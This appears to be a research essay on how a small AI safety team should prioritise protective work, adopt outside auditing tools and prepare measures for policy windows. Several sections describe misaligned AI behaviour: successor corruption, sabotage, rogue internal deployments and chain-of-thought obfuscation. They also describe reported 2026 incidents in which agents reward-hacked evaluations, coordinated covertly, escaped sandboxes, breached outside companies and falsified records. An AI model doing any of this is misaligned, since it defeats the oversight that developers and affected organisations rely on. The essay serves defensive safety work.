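The dispute over outside pressure depends on what a government would do with good evidence. Greenblatt and Larsen want a company that catches its AI scheming to tell the public and use the evidence to push for an international agreement. But they also think it very plausible that the government would remain unconvinced or be too incompetent to coordinate a slowdown, and that companies would keep using AI systems they had repeatedly caught misbehaving. Those who favour speaking out answer that decision-makers who understand the danger will act somewhat more sensibly in ways nobody can predict, even if they never order a stop. If Greenblatt and Larsen are right about governments, a team of ten should spend most of its time on protective or alignment work and make gathering evidence a smaller project.

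Greenblatt also disagrees with Bowman about when a company needs the strongest security. For the first AI that can replace people in remote work, Bowman asks for roughly as much security as a company can manage without heavily interfering with its own research, and he leaves stronger precautions for broadly superhuman systems. Greenblatt replied that this is too late and that a company needs protection against the best-resourced state attacks once AI speeds up AI research more than fivefold. In 2024 he called this the most important thing to improve if time is short. A team of ten can't provide either level of security, but it can pass the argument on to the security staff, who may well want a bigger budget for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

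## Which protective tasks would cost most if they were skipped?

The loss from skipping a task is the risk reduction it would have provided, minus what the team gains by putting the time to its next best use. Locking the building at night is important, for example, but a safety team loses nothing by ignoring it if a guard already does it. So the team needs to know what harm each protective task prevents, whether somebody else would do it anyway, and whether the team could make up for skipping it later.

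### What a misaligned AI would go after

Greenblatt and Larsen rank the threats before the handoff in a slightly surprising order. The top threat is an AI corrupting its successors, which means secretly shaping the next model to serve the current one's aims. AIs sabotaging safety work come second, AIs gaining influence inside the company third, and AIs escaping only fourth.

They reach this conclusion by considering the situation from the AI's side. The AI systems running in the largest data centres will probably end up with most of the power, and each generation will help train and check the next. A misaligned AI therefore gains most by passing its aims on to its successors. It will have the opportunity to do so because the company will use it to design algorithms and produce training data.

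Sabotage ranks high because the roadmap counts on AI labour for much of the safety research. If the AI systems quietly do that research badly, the company may hand off to an AI that has tricked it. Or it may notice the problem and still have to risk using a system nobody can vouch for. Influence over people could be just as bad, since an AI with real political control of a company could get the staff to switch off the protections. Greenblatt and Larsen put influence below sabotage only because they guess influence is harder to achieve.

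An AI that escapes loses the company's compute, which is what it needs most. It would then have to team up with a rival AI project, illegally acquire an enormous amount of compute, or cause a catastrophe with very little compute. Greenblatt and Larsen don't dismiss these routes, but each one adds a step that an AI inside the company doesn't need. Discussions of AI risk often give escape more prominence than this. For example, Shlegeris's standard for a careful developer is a low chance of escape.

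They also worry about rogue internal deployments, in which an AI runs unmonitored copies of itself on the company's own machines. Such a deployment would help the AI with nearly everything else on the list, so they treat preventing it as a priority in itself. Because the AI never leaves the company, defences that monitor only the company's borders won't detect it.

This ranking of tasks is for a company that cares about safety. It probably also holds for a company that is indifferent to safety, though this is an inference. An indifferent company has less safety work for AI to sabotage, but it will use AI at least as heavily to build its next model and will check the results less.

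### Five tasks and what they cost

The table compares five protective tasks for a ten-person team with three months. The staffing figures are rough guesses and not any author's.

| Task | Main harm it prevents | Person-months | Compliance overhead | Would others do it? | Can the team repair the omission later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the company's internal AI use | Corrupted successors, sabotaged safety work, rogue internal deployments | 6–9 | Low, if nobody has to wait for approval | Partly: security staff look for intruders | Partly, if the company keeps records |
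| Check that test environments are really isolated | AI reaching real systems during tests, or learning to | 2–3 | Low to check, moderate to fix | Uncertain: each group may leave it to another | The environment, yes; the damage, no |
| Test each model for misalignment before internal use | A misaligned AI helping to build its successor | 4–6 | Low, unless colleagues must wait for the result | Mainly for models the public will use | Partly |
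| Keep the chain of thought readable | AI hiding its plans from reviewers | 1–2, to measure and warn | High, because it limits how colleagues train models | Partly: researchers use it to find faults | With difficulty, if at all |
| Protect model weights | Theft, or an AI copying itself out | 10 or more | High | Yes: the security department | No |

Excluding the weights, the tasks would take 13 to 20 person-months. The team has 30, but perhaps only 20 after its work on access and allies. It could just about do all the tasks badly, or do two or three well.

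Reviewing internal AI use addresses the most threats, because corrupted training data and sabotaged research would both arise in the course of the company's ordinary AI work. The security department will do some reviewing anyway, but it mostly looks for intruders, whereas a misaligned AI is an authorised user doing its assigned job. If the team skips the review, someone can still learn what happened months later, but only if the company has kept full records. Even a team with no time for review should probably ask the company to keep them, which might take a few days.

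Test environments need attention because developers use them to find out what their most capable models can do on difficult and sometimes dangerous tasks, often with fewer safeguards than usual. If the environment has an outside connection that nobody knows about, the model practises on real targets. Checking for one doesn't take long, but the test's author, the server operator and the environment's supplier can each believe that somebody else has done it.

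Companies usually test a model before releasing it to the public, but a model for internal use may never go through those tests, even though it could be producing training data for its successor. At an indifferent company, nobody will wait for the safety team's results, so the team has to test the model while colleagues are already using it. These tests are still useful, but a warning in week three can't undo what the model did to its successor in the first two weeks. A scheming model would behave well in the tests, so failing them is strong evidence of a problem, but passing them is fairly weak evidence of safety.

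Protecting the model weights is probably the task, of the five, that the ten could skip with the least harm, despite the priority that Greenblatt, Larsen and Hobbhahn give to security. Neglecting the weights would be the worst omission in one respect, because a theft can't be undone. But a company can be indifferent to misalignment and still not want a rival to get its most valuable asset for free. Its security department will protect the weights, perhaps not well enough, but ten more people wouldn't make much difference.

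### Why unreadable reasoning may be hard to repair

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a developer can learn a lot from a model's written reasoning, and why this may not last. The contributors, who include Greenblatt, Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo, Shah and Shlegeris, come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere.

A model may reveal its plans in its reasoning because it needs to write them down. Nearly all leading AI systems are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and then reads it. If a task takes enough successive steps, the model has to do some of the work in the text, which serves as its working memory. Models also tend to write out reasoning they could do without writing it down. That habit offers weaker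 protection because a model could stop doing it without losing any ability.

Developers usually train these models by rewarding only the final answer, so a model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look innocent. As a result, models that cheat have often written something like "Let's hack" in their reasoning first.

Korbak and colleagues list several changes that could spoil this. If a developer greatly expands training that rewards only results, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. A developer may also train the reasoning directly, perhaps to make it shorter or less offensive. Rewarding answers for looking good can have a similar effect, because the same model writes both the answer and the reasoning. New designs might let models think without words. Even careful researchers who read the reasoning to find cheats and then close the loopholes may, over several training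 runs, end up favouring models whose cheating doesn't show.

Suppose a model cheats on ten tasks in a hundred, and its reasoning mentions the cheating every time. The developer then starts to penalise any reasoning that mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by doing the tasks honestly or by cheating without mentioning it, and the second earns more reward as long as cheating is still rewarded. In both cases, a monitor that reads the reasoning now finds nothing. This makes the damage hard to repair, partly because training the model to be open again requires knowing when its reasoning leaves out cheating, and the developer used to detect cheating by reading that reasoning.

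This argument for why the damage lasts is an inference from the paper. Korbak and colleagues don't call the loss permanent, and they suggest that a developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the change. That works if the company has kept a copy and is willing to discard the training it has done since, but an indifferent company probably won't discard several weeks of training. Going back to a checkpoint also doesn't help if the problem is the model's basic design.

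People can reasonably disagree about how much it is worth to keep a model's reasoning readable. Nobody yet knows how much training pressure the reasoning can take before it becomes misleading, and training it directly might even improve alignment enough to justify a small loss of readability. Readable reasoning with nothing suspicious in it also doesn't prove that a model is safe, since some harmful actions may need very little thought.

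In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, so the loss of readability is no longer only a forecast. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it would require chain-of-thought monitoring wherever models of Astra's class use tools. It now relies more on this monitoring just as the reasoning has become less informative.

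A team of ten that doesn't control training can still measure how readable each new model's reasoning is and warn colleagues when a planned reward would affect it. The team can also ask the company to save a copy of the model before applying the reward, which takes almost no effort and lets the company go back to the earlier version. Some colleagues will be sympathetic because they can often spot a broken experiment by reading the model's reasoning.

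### Ten weeks at OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI ran many copies of its models as agents, each with its own task, and left out many of the safeguards on its public products to see the models' full ability. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible.

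Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could use a shared internal service for installing software to leave each other messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood.

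The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. This looks much more like cheating that escalated than like scheming, though the agents did work to hide the cheating from the scorer.

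Of the five tasks, review mattered most by its absence. OpenAI already had monitors that read the chain of thought during many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it didn't run them on these tests. The agents' reasoning was easy to understand. One agent noted that it was attacking another company, "potentially outside intended scope", and reasoned that it still had a goal to reach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI was judging its own monitors after improving them with hindsight, but a working monitor would probably have caught reasoning this explicit.

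People had also noticed warning signs. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message between agents to 12 May. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the messages and agents getting online when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board. The leaders who handled the 5 July problem hadn't understood what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

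On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, ten weeks after the first message and nine days after the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation, on 19 July, came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network and did not concern Hugging Face.

Under Greenblatt and Larsen's ranking of threats, that internal activity is more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, although the attack got the headlines. On 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, which is closer to a rogue internal deployment than anything that happened at Hugging Face. Agents trying to raise a test score had limited use for such access, but an AI that meant to corrupt its successor could have used it very effectively.

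The isolation of the test environment also failed, even though OpenAI had tested it. The agents reached the internet by combining previously unknown flaws, which ten people with three spare person-months might also have missed. But according to OpenAI, the agents built the first message board with access they already had, without exploiting any flaw. Someone might well have caught that in an afternoon by asking whether supposedly separate agents could leave anything where others would find it.

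The hole had also been open while OpenAI was training the internal model, so closing it in July didn't repair the damage. In a training run that contributed to the model, unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent over time, and the training reinforced some of the probing. OpenAI locked the model away and stopped work on others derived from it. A company that cared less might have patched the environment and kept the model.

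Those trends also mean that a misalignment test before July could have given a warning. OpenAI has since built one that measures how readily a model breaks into the systems around it. The rate of break-ins could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A safety team that tested only that version would have badly underestimated the danger from the model its colleagues were running. The ten should test models in the form their colleagues use, which may have far fewer safeguards than the public product.

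Wijk and colleagues found that the agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own work, which weakens the case for keeping records and reviewing them later. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. A team that postpones its review needs records that the AI systems can't change.

### Three breaches at Anthropic and a Medicare portal

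Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from, or while interacting with, an outside supplier's test environment and then got into a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and Anthropic started looking on 23 July and had found all three by the next day. The earliest case therefore went undetected for twelve to sixteen weeks, although the search took about two days. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything.

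The isolation check mattered most here. All three models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation, so a test for misalignment would probably have found little wrong with them. Regular review wouldn't have prevented the first breach, but it could have caught that breach in April and perhaps prevented the others.

The review would have had to be thorough. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, reports that six of 141,006 runs were affected. If a team had read 1% of the runs at random, about 1,400 of them, it would have had only a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Even at 10%, it would more likely than not have missed them all. Spot checks, the natural choice for a team short of time, are nearly useless for finding something this rare, so the team needs AI to search every run.

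Reading records closely is expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. They had around 1,300 records of agents' work, so they used roughly $300 per record. At that price, reading Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have cost about $43 million. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's records were extremely long and the $400,000 also paid for experiments. But it suggests that a small team should search all the records cheaply and save its money for reading the few that look suspicious.

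The remaining case involved access in June to a portal for Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the delay of about two months suggests that regular review was missing here too. The dates alone can't show whether better isolation would have prevented the access.

### What these cases can tell a team of ten

OpenAI and Anthropic had larger safety staffs than the ten people in the scenario. If a company that had already built monitors ran some of its riskiest tests without them, an indifferent company will probably leave bigger gaps in monitoring. Someone on the team could usefully spend their first week listing the places where AI runs without review.

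The cases don't show that ten people would have done better. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced the activity to the right test and let it continue. Employees who can't give orders might have found the messages in May and been told that the activity could continue. They could have helped more on 5 July by telling the responders what another team had already seen. Anyone who talked to both groups could have done this without any authority.

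Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes largely from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report, although the investigators write that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Lowenstein Sandler warns that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry.

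The biggest limitation is that people can only study the incidents they find. Tens of thousands of messages and an outage are hard to overlook forever, and Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate a break-in. A corrupted successor or subtly bad safety research has no victim who would raise the alarm. The 2026 cases therefore provide a lot of evidence about AI reaching systems outside the company, which is close to the threat that Greenblatt and Larsen rank fourth, but very little about the two threats they rank highest, so the cases neither confirm nor refute their ranking. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

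Judging by the threats and the incidents together, a team of ten would probably lose most by skipping the review of internal AI use, provided the review includes the company's tests. This ranking is an inference, and no author has published it for such a team. Review bears most directly on corrupted successors and sabotaged research, and nobody else is likely to do it fully. Without it, problems went undiscovered for weeks or months in 2026. Isolation checks come next. They prevent less of what Greenblatt and Larsen fear most but take perhaps a third as much time.

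Keeping the model's reasoning readable is harder to rank. Losing that readability would probably do more damage than a leaky test environment, because it would also weaken the review. But the team of ten has little say in how the company trains its models, so its part is small and takes little effort. It should do that part early, before the training that would damage readability. Misalignment tests before internal use rank next, mainly because an indifferent company won't wait for the results and a scheming model may pass. Protecting the model weights comes last, unless the security department turns out not to be protecting them.

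## How can the team put outside researchers' techniques to use?

Ten people can't invent their own methods for reviewing AI use, checking test environments and testing each new model within three months. Shlegeris argues that they shouldn't have to, because many more people outside the company are concerned about dangerous AI, and they can multiply what the ten accomplish by producing research the team can use.

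His advice to the outsiders depends on who is ahead. If one irresponsible company clearly leads, he thinks more responsible companies behind it should maybe prioritise research that the leader can import over reducing the risks from their own AI. That is a lot to ask of a company, because it would be spending its safety budget on a competitor's product. If instead several companies deploy powerful AI at once and some are careless, he thinks the ten should concentrate on stopping their own company from causing a catastrophe. They should give up on using its AI to produce research for everyone's benefit, since people at other AI companies can do that.

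A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* noted that companies keep some information about their capabilities private, so one company probably can't be sure that another is far ahead. The commenter was asking whether companies would ever yield to a leader, but the same problem affects Shlegeris's first version, because a company that doesn't know it is behind will keep working on its own risks. The ten therefore can't count on anyone making a tool to fit their company, and will mostly have to adapt what already exists.

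### What makes a technique easy to adopt

Shlegeris gives two criteria for choosing a technique, low cost and low compliance overhead. The way techniques have spread so far suggests that a technique should also have working code, tests on comparable models, and someone responsible for it after adoption. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 for anyone to use, does well on most of these criteria.

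A researcher using Petri describes a scenario in a paragraph of plain English. In one example, an AI adviser at an investment firm discovers that its owners will update it the next day to push risky investments on every client. One AI model, the auditor, plays the people and simulates the software in the scenario while the model under test responds. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for deception, self-preservation and other behaviour, and researchers read the transcripts that look worst.

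Code matters because it contains fixes that a paper can only describe. *Petri* (2025) reports that Anthropic had been building such auditing agents for about a year. Early versions asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal, or badgered the model until it misbehaved. A team that started from the paper alone would probably repeat most of these mistakes.

The team should also choose techniques that have worked on models like the company's own. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models from several developers. Two of them, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, often formatted tool calls incorrectly when Anthropic accessed them through an outside service, which made their results hard to interpret. A team whose model uses an unusual format should expect some similar problems.

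The compute is easy to scale down. For each model, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios with each of five auditors, producing 555 transcripts, and had five judges score every transcript, producing 2,775 scores. It used several judges to reduce bias, and found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. A team with one auditor and one judge would need 111 transcripts and 111 scores, a fifth and a twenty-fifth of Anthropic's totals. One person spending ten minutes on each transcript could look through them all in two and a half days.

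Petri also doesn't interfere with other teams' work, because it tests a finished copy of a model. A technique that changes how colleagues train the model might reduce risk more, but the safety team would need their consent for each new training run.

The last criterion, and the easiest to forget, is that the tool has an owner who will repair it when the company changes its internal software and run it when a new model appears. Petri has had an outside owner since May 2026, when Anthropic handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. Meridian can maintain the public version, but not whatever the team has attached to it inside the company.

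### From a published paper to a measure in use

Suppose two members of the team want to use Petri on an internal research model that will never be released. The figures below are rough estimates made for this example.

| Step | Where the time goes | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tool | Reading the paper, the licence and the known failures | 1 |
| Get permission | Security review of outside software, access to the model, compute | 2 |
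| Connect it | Adapting the tool to the company's own software | 2 |
| Repeat a known result | Running it on a public model to see whether it works | 1 |
| Rewrite the scenarios | Matching the instructions and tools that colleagues really give the model | 3 |
| Check the scoring | Reading transcripts and comparing them with the judge's scores | 2 |
| Report and hand over | Explaining the results, writing instructions, finding an owner | 1 |

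The total is 12 person-weeks, or a little under three person-months. If the owner then spends a week on each of six later models, the whole task takes about four person-months, the low end of the range given earlier for testing models before internal use.

Anthropic says that Petri lets researchers test a hypothesis "in minutes". That may well be right once everything works, but getting to that point takes the team several weeks. Reading and choosing take only one of the 12 person-weeks, so a team that plans an adoption by how long the paper takes to understand will underestimate the work by a factor of about ten. Two people could finish in six weeks if they never had to wait for anyone. They should ask for permission on the first day and repeat the known result on a public model while they wait for an answer.

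Rewriting the scenarios takes the most work, but the team can't skip it, because OpenAI's model looked much safer under ChatGPT's instructions. Petri 3.0, which came out with the handover, reduces this work. Anthropic describes an add-on called Dish that runs the tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software.

These figures also limit Shlegeris's argument. A team with 20 usable person-months could adopt about seven tools at 12 person-weeks each, if it did nothing else. Once outsiders have published seven good techniques, an eighth helps the ten-person team only if it replaces a worse one. A hundred more researchers could still help a great deal, but mainly by making tools quicker to adopt. If they cut the time from 12 person-weeks to six, they would free more than a month of someone's time for every tool the team adopts.

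### What has moved between organisations

The clearest transfer so far is from Anthropic to a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports an automated alignment audit with an internal tool "built off of Petri 2.0". The audit was part of the safety assessment for a publicly released model, so xAI did more than cite Petri or try it out. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) came out on 22 January and xAI published its results on 7 April, so xAI adopted the new version within eleven weeks at most. It may have started with the first version, in which case adoption could have taken up to six months.

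xAI compared the new model with its two predecessors. One set of scenarios tested whether the model would act, without being asked, against an operator who was doing something highly unethical. Grok 4.20 acted against the user in 14% of these, down from 22% for Grok 4.1, and against xAI in 4%, down from 12%. But when the instructions from whoever had set the model up encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of scenarios, up from 20%. xAI explains this as a side effect of following such instructions more closely. It also reworked the tool to make the scenarios more realistic, the sort of work that gets the most time in the table. xAI gives no staff figures, so nobody can check the estimate against its experience.

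This case is more encouraging for the team of ten than a transfer to a very careful developer would be, because xAI had released its newest model nine months earlier without the usual safety document (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Whatever xAI's leaders thought of misalignment by April, someone there got a rival's tool running.

The audit may not have lasted. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, don't mention one, though xAI could have continued it without reporting it publicly. Both cards do include another outside test, MASK, a set of questions that give a model a reason to lie. Testers record the model's answer under pressure, ask separately what it believes, and compare the two. xAI may have kept MASK because a fixed set of questions that produces one number is much easier to rerun than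 an audit that needs someone to write scenarios and read transcripts, but xAI doesn't give a reason.

xAI also changed how it grades MASK, so that obvious role-playing no longer counts as lying. The dishonesty rate was 27% for Grok 4.20 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Some of that enormous fall may come from the new grading. The change may be perfectly sensible, but a team that wants to know whether models are getting more honest should run the old grading alongside the new one at least once.

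Companies also adopt training methods that others publish. To teach Grok 4.20 to refuse harmful requests, xAI used a method "similar in spirit" to one that OpenAI researchers published in 2024, and for some subjects it used techniques like those in a later OpenAI paper. It seems to have rebuilt these methods from the papers, which takes more work than installing a tool. Companies want their products to refuse embarrassing requests, so xAI had a commercial reason to make the effort. A developer that doesn't care about scheming would get no comparable benefit from a training method that reduces it.

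Organisations that test AI have adopted each other's software more thoroughly than developers have. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote Inspect, a framework for building and running tests that works with models from many developers. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it spent three months trying the framework, ran into problems, and switched anyway. It expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken Apollo months to build, such as secure environments for testing agents. AISI reports that Apollo now builds all its new tests on Inspect, that other government bodies use it, and that more than 240 people have contributed to its main code.

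Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, which came from AISI, a government institute. AISI used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the tool's public release, and later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. xAI built its own tool on Petri and, as far as the published accounts show, didn't need help from Anthropic or AISI. A team of ten can't spare three months for a trial like Apollo's, but it can rely on Apollo's conclusion instead.

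Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models in the summer of 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic ran its in-house tests on four public OpenAI models and two of its own, after each company had relaxed some of its outer safety filters for the other. The main part used an auditing agent like Petri's, and the misuse scores came from about 1,250 long conversations. Overall, OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with serious misuse.

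This exchange was a pilot, and neither company adopted the other's tests during it. It took two to three months, from the first tests in June to publication in late August. Bowman and colleagues still found it useful, because OpenAI's results taught them about limitations in their own models and the work helped them improve their tools. Less than six weeks after publication, anyone could approximately recreate the results with Petri, a public tool. Petri is more useful to a team of ten than the exchange was, because the team can use it without needing two companies' leaders to agree.

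The anti-scheming work of September 2025 was also a collaboration, between Apollo and OpenAI. Outsiders can do research like this only if a company gives them access to its models. If an indifferent developer already has such an arrangement, the team should try to keep it going, but a team with three months left would be unwise to spend them negotiating a new one.

### Why an outside technique may fail inside

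A technique that worked on one model may not work on another. Bowman and colleagues left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the interface their tools supported best. They also couldn't use any test that depends on a model's private reasoning. A team can solve compatibility problems by connecting the tool to the model, and a team inside the company may have access to the private reasoning that outsiders lack.

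Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that Apollo found more of this in Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. Meta followed up and found signs that recognising a test had affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. These were mainly outside evaluations whose materials were public, which Meta thinks may have contributed. This is a problem for exportable research, because publishing a test for others to use may also let future models learn it. The team can partly avoid this by borrowing the software and writing private scenarios. xAI used handwritten ones, and Grok 4.20 still said that it suspected a test in about 9% of audits. xAI points out that a model could also suspect a test without saying so.

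Anthropic warns that Petri scores are rarely useful as absolute values because they depend so heavily on which scenarios the researcher chose. A manager will learn nothing from "Our model scored 0.2 for deception", so the team should run the same scenarios on the company's previous model, and perhaps a competitor's, and report the difference.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can contribute. The models in the 2025 exchange were already public, but outsiders can't test an internal model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if they don't know it exists. They can avoid this problem by giving the company a tool to run on its own models, since nothing then has to leave the company. Bowman and colleagues add that companies publish a lot of their own evaluation work late or not at all, so outsiders may spend months on something a company has already tried. Nobody has a similar solution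 for this duplicated work.

Managers may also distrust outside research, particularly from a competitor. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian partly for this reason, so that the industry would see its results as neutral. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the handover to early May, a month after xAI's report, so at least one competitor hadn't waited for a neutral owner. The ten can give a sceptical manager a better reply by running the outside tool on the company's own model, so that the evidence comes from inside the company.

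A team at a secretive company will be allowed to share very little, but adopting outside techniques mostly requires information to flow inwards. The team can't ask a tool's developers why it behaves strangely on a model they have never heard of, but it can often reproduce the fault on a public model and report that instead, if the company's rules allow it. Publishing results may take weeks of approvals and use up goodwill the team needs for other things. In Shlegeris's scenario with several careless companies, the ten-person team can leave publishing to people elsewhere. If its company is the sole leader, the team may be the only people with evidence about the most dangerous system, which makes publishing easier to justify.

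Finally, a company can adopt a test and ignore the result. In 2025 xAI set itself a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK. A week later it announced a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on LessWrong. xAI argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. More broadly, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that the safety frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lack numerical limits, truly independent audits, or clarity about who decides.

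A team of ten can't force others to act on a test result, so it should prefer tests whose results it can act on itself. For example, if an audit finds that a model hides its mistakes from users, the team can review that model's work more closely without asking for permission.

### What to take up and what to leave

Nearly all the documented cases of developers adopting outside researchers' techniques involve tests, and the few others involve training methods. These are the easiest techniques to import, but none is a system for reviewing a company's everyday AI use, which is probably the most harmful task to skip.

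Petri's judge may close some of that gap. It first quotes the important passages in a long transcript and then writes a summary from them, which Anthropic found made it invent fewer details. Reviewing records of real work is a similar task, so the ten could start by using the judge on the company's own records, then add Petri's auditor and scenarios when they begin testing new models. This order is an inference from the earlier ranking of tasks. Nobody has published evidence that the judge works well on real records, so before relying on it, the team should check its results against a few hundred records that people have read.

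Inspect is worth adopting at the same time, since Petri requires it. AISI also offers tools for isolating agents during tests, which could save the team some work on test environments. Someone inside the company still has to check how those environments are connected to its other systems, because outsiders can't see that.

Fixed sets of questions such as MASK come next. Each takes a few days, and colleagues can keep running them if the safety team disappears. One or two are enough, because a model may learn to recognise them. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes another candidate, PropensityBench, which gives a model simulated access to risky options, such as hacking a competitor's network, and measures how often the model takes them. PropensityBench is closer to what went wrong in 2026 than a test of honesty such as MASK.

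The team can ignore most of the rest, even some very good research. A paper without code will usually take too long to rebuild. A result shown only on much smaller models may not carry over, and the team has no time to test it. New training methods are for the colleagues who train the model, so a team without an ally among them should skip these methods unless they also improve the product and somebody else wants to do the work. Improvements to a tool that already runs can wait unless it has stopped working on the company's newest model.

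## What should be built small now so that it can be expanded later?

Even with borrowed tools, a team of ten will probably review only part of the company's AI use. It has too little compute to cover the rest, and colleagues won't accept much that slows them down. Both limits depend on political will, which can rise within days if something frightens the company's leaders. A prepared measure is a safety measure that the team builds and tests at small scale so that the company can expand it quickly if political will rises.

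The main reason to prepare before an incident is that there may be too little time afterwards. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, according to a critical letter from U.S. Rep. Casar's office. OpenAI's first pause in training lasted two weeks, and its second, in September, lasted eleven days at most. Setting up a review of internal AI use takes perhaps six to nine person-months, or two to three months for three people. If a team that size started on the day of the incident, it might still be asking for access when training resumed.

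### Why political will rises and falls

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why the American government suddenly acts on a problem after ignoring it for years. In his account, problems, proposals and politics develop mostly separately. Accidents draw attention to a problem, specialists work out proposals whether or not anyone wants them yet, and elections change what politicians will support. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics change, and advocates then have a short time to attach a proposal to the problem. The window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, the event that opened it drops out of the news, or nobody has a workable proposal to offer.

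Kingdon studied governments, so applying his account to a company is an inference. It seems to fit, because managers also have little attention and find it easier to approve something that already works. Kingdon noticed that advocates spend years getting people used to an idea before it can be adopted. The safety team has only months, but it can describe the measure to a few managers early on, so that they don't first hear of it during a crisis.

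Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, attributes a similar view to the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens only in crises and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of the same plan goes further, arguing that people should put most of their energy into preparing for the unlikely futures in which they get lucky, and that a sudden rise in political will is one of the most likely kinds of luck. Most of their energy is probably too much for ten people with three months, because they also have to deal with the AI the company is running now.

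A jump in AI capabilities can create political will without an accident. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four California bills on AI safety, including some it hadn't supported before. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) gives the recent jump in capabilities as the reason for reconsidering. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, so this is a company's lobbyist explaining its position. But Anthropic had also started a large security effort in April because its newest model was so capable. The ten should therefore have their request ready before the company's next big improvement in capabilities, as well as for the next accident.

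### What OpenAI and Anthropic already had

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for about nine months before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. IT Brief UK reports that the monitoring system had run for five months when OpenAI described it in March 2026, so it must have started around October 2025. By the summer, OpenAI also monitored many training runs, but not the tests that led to the attack.

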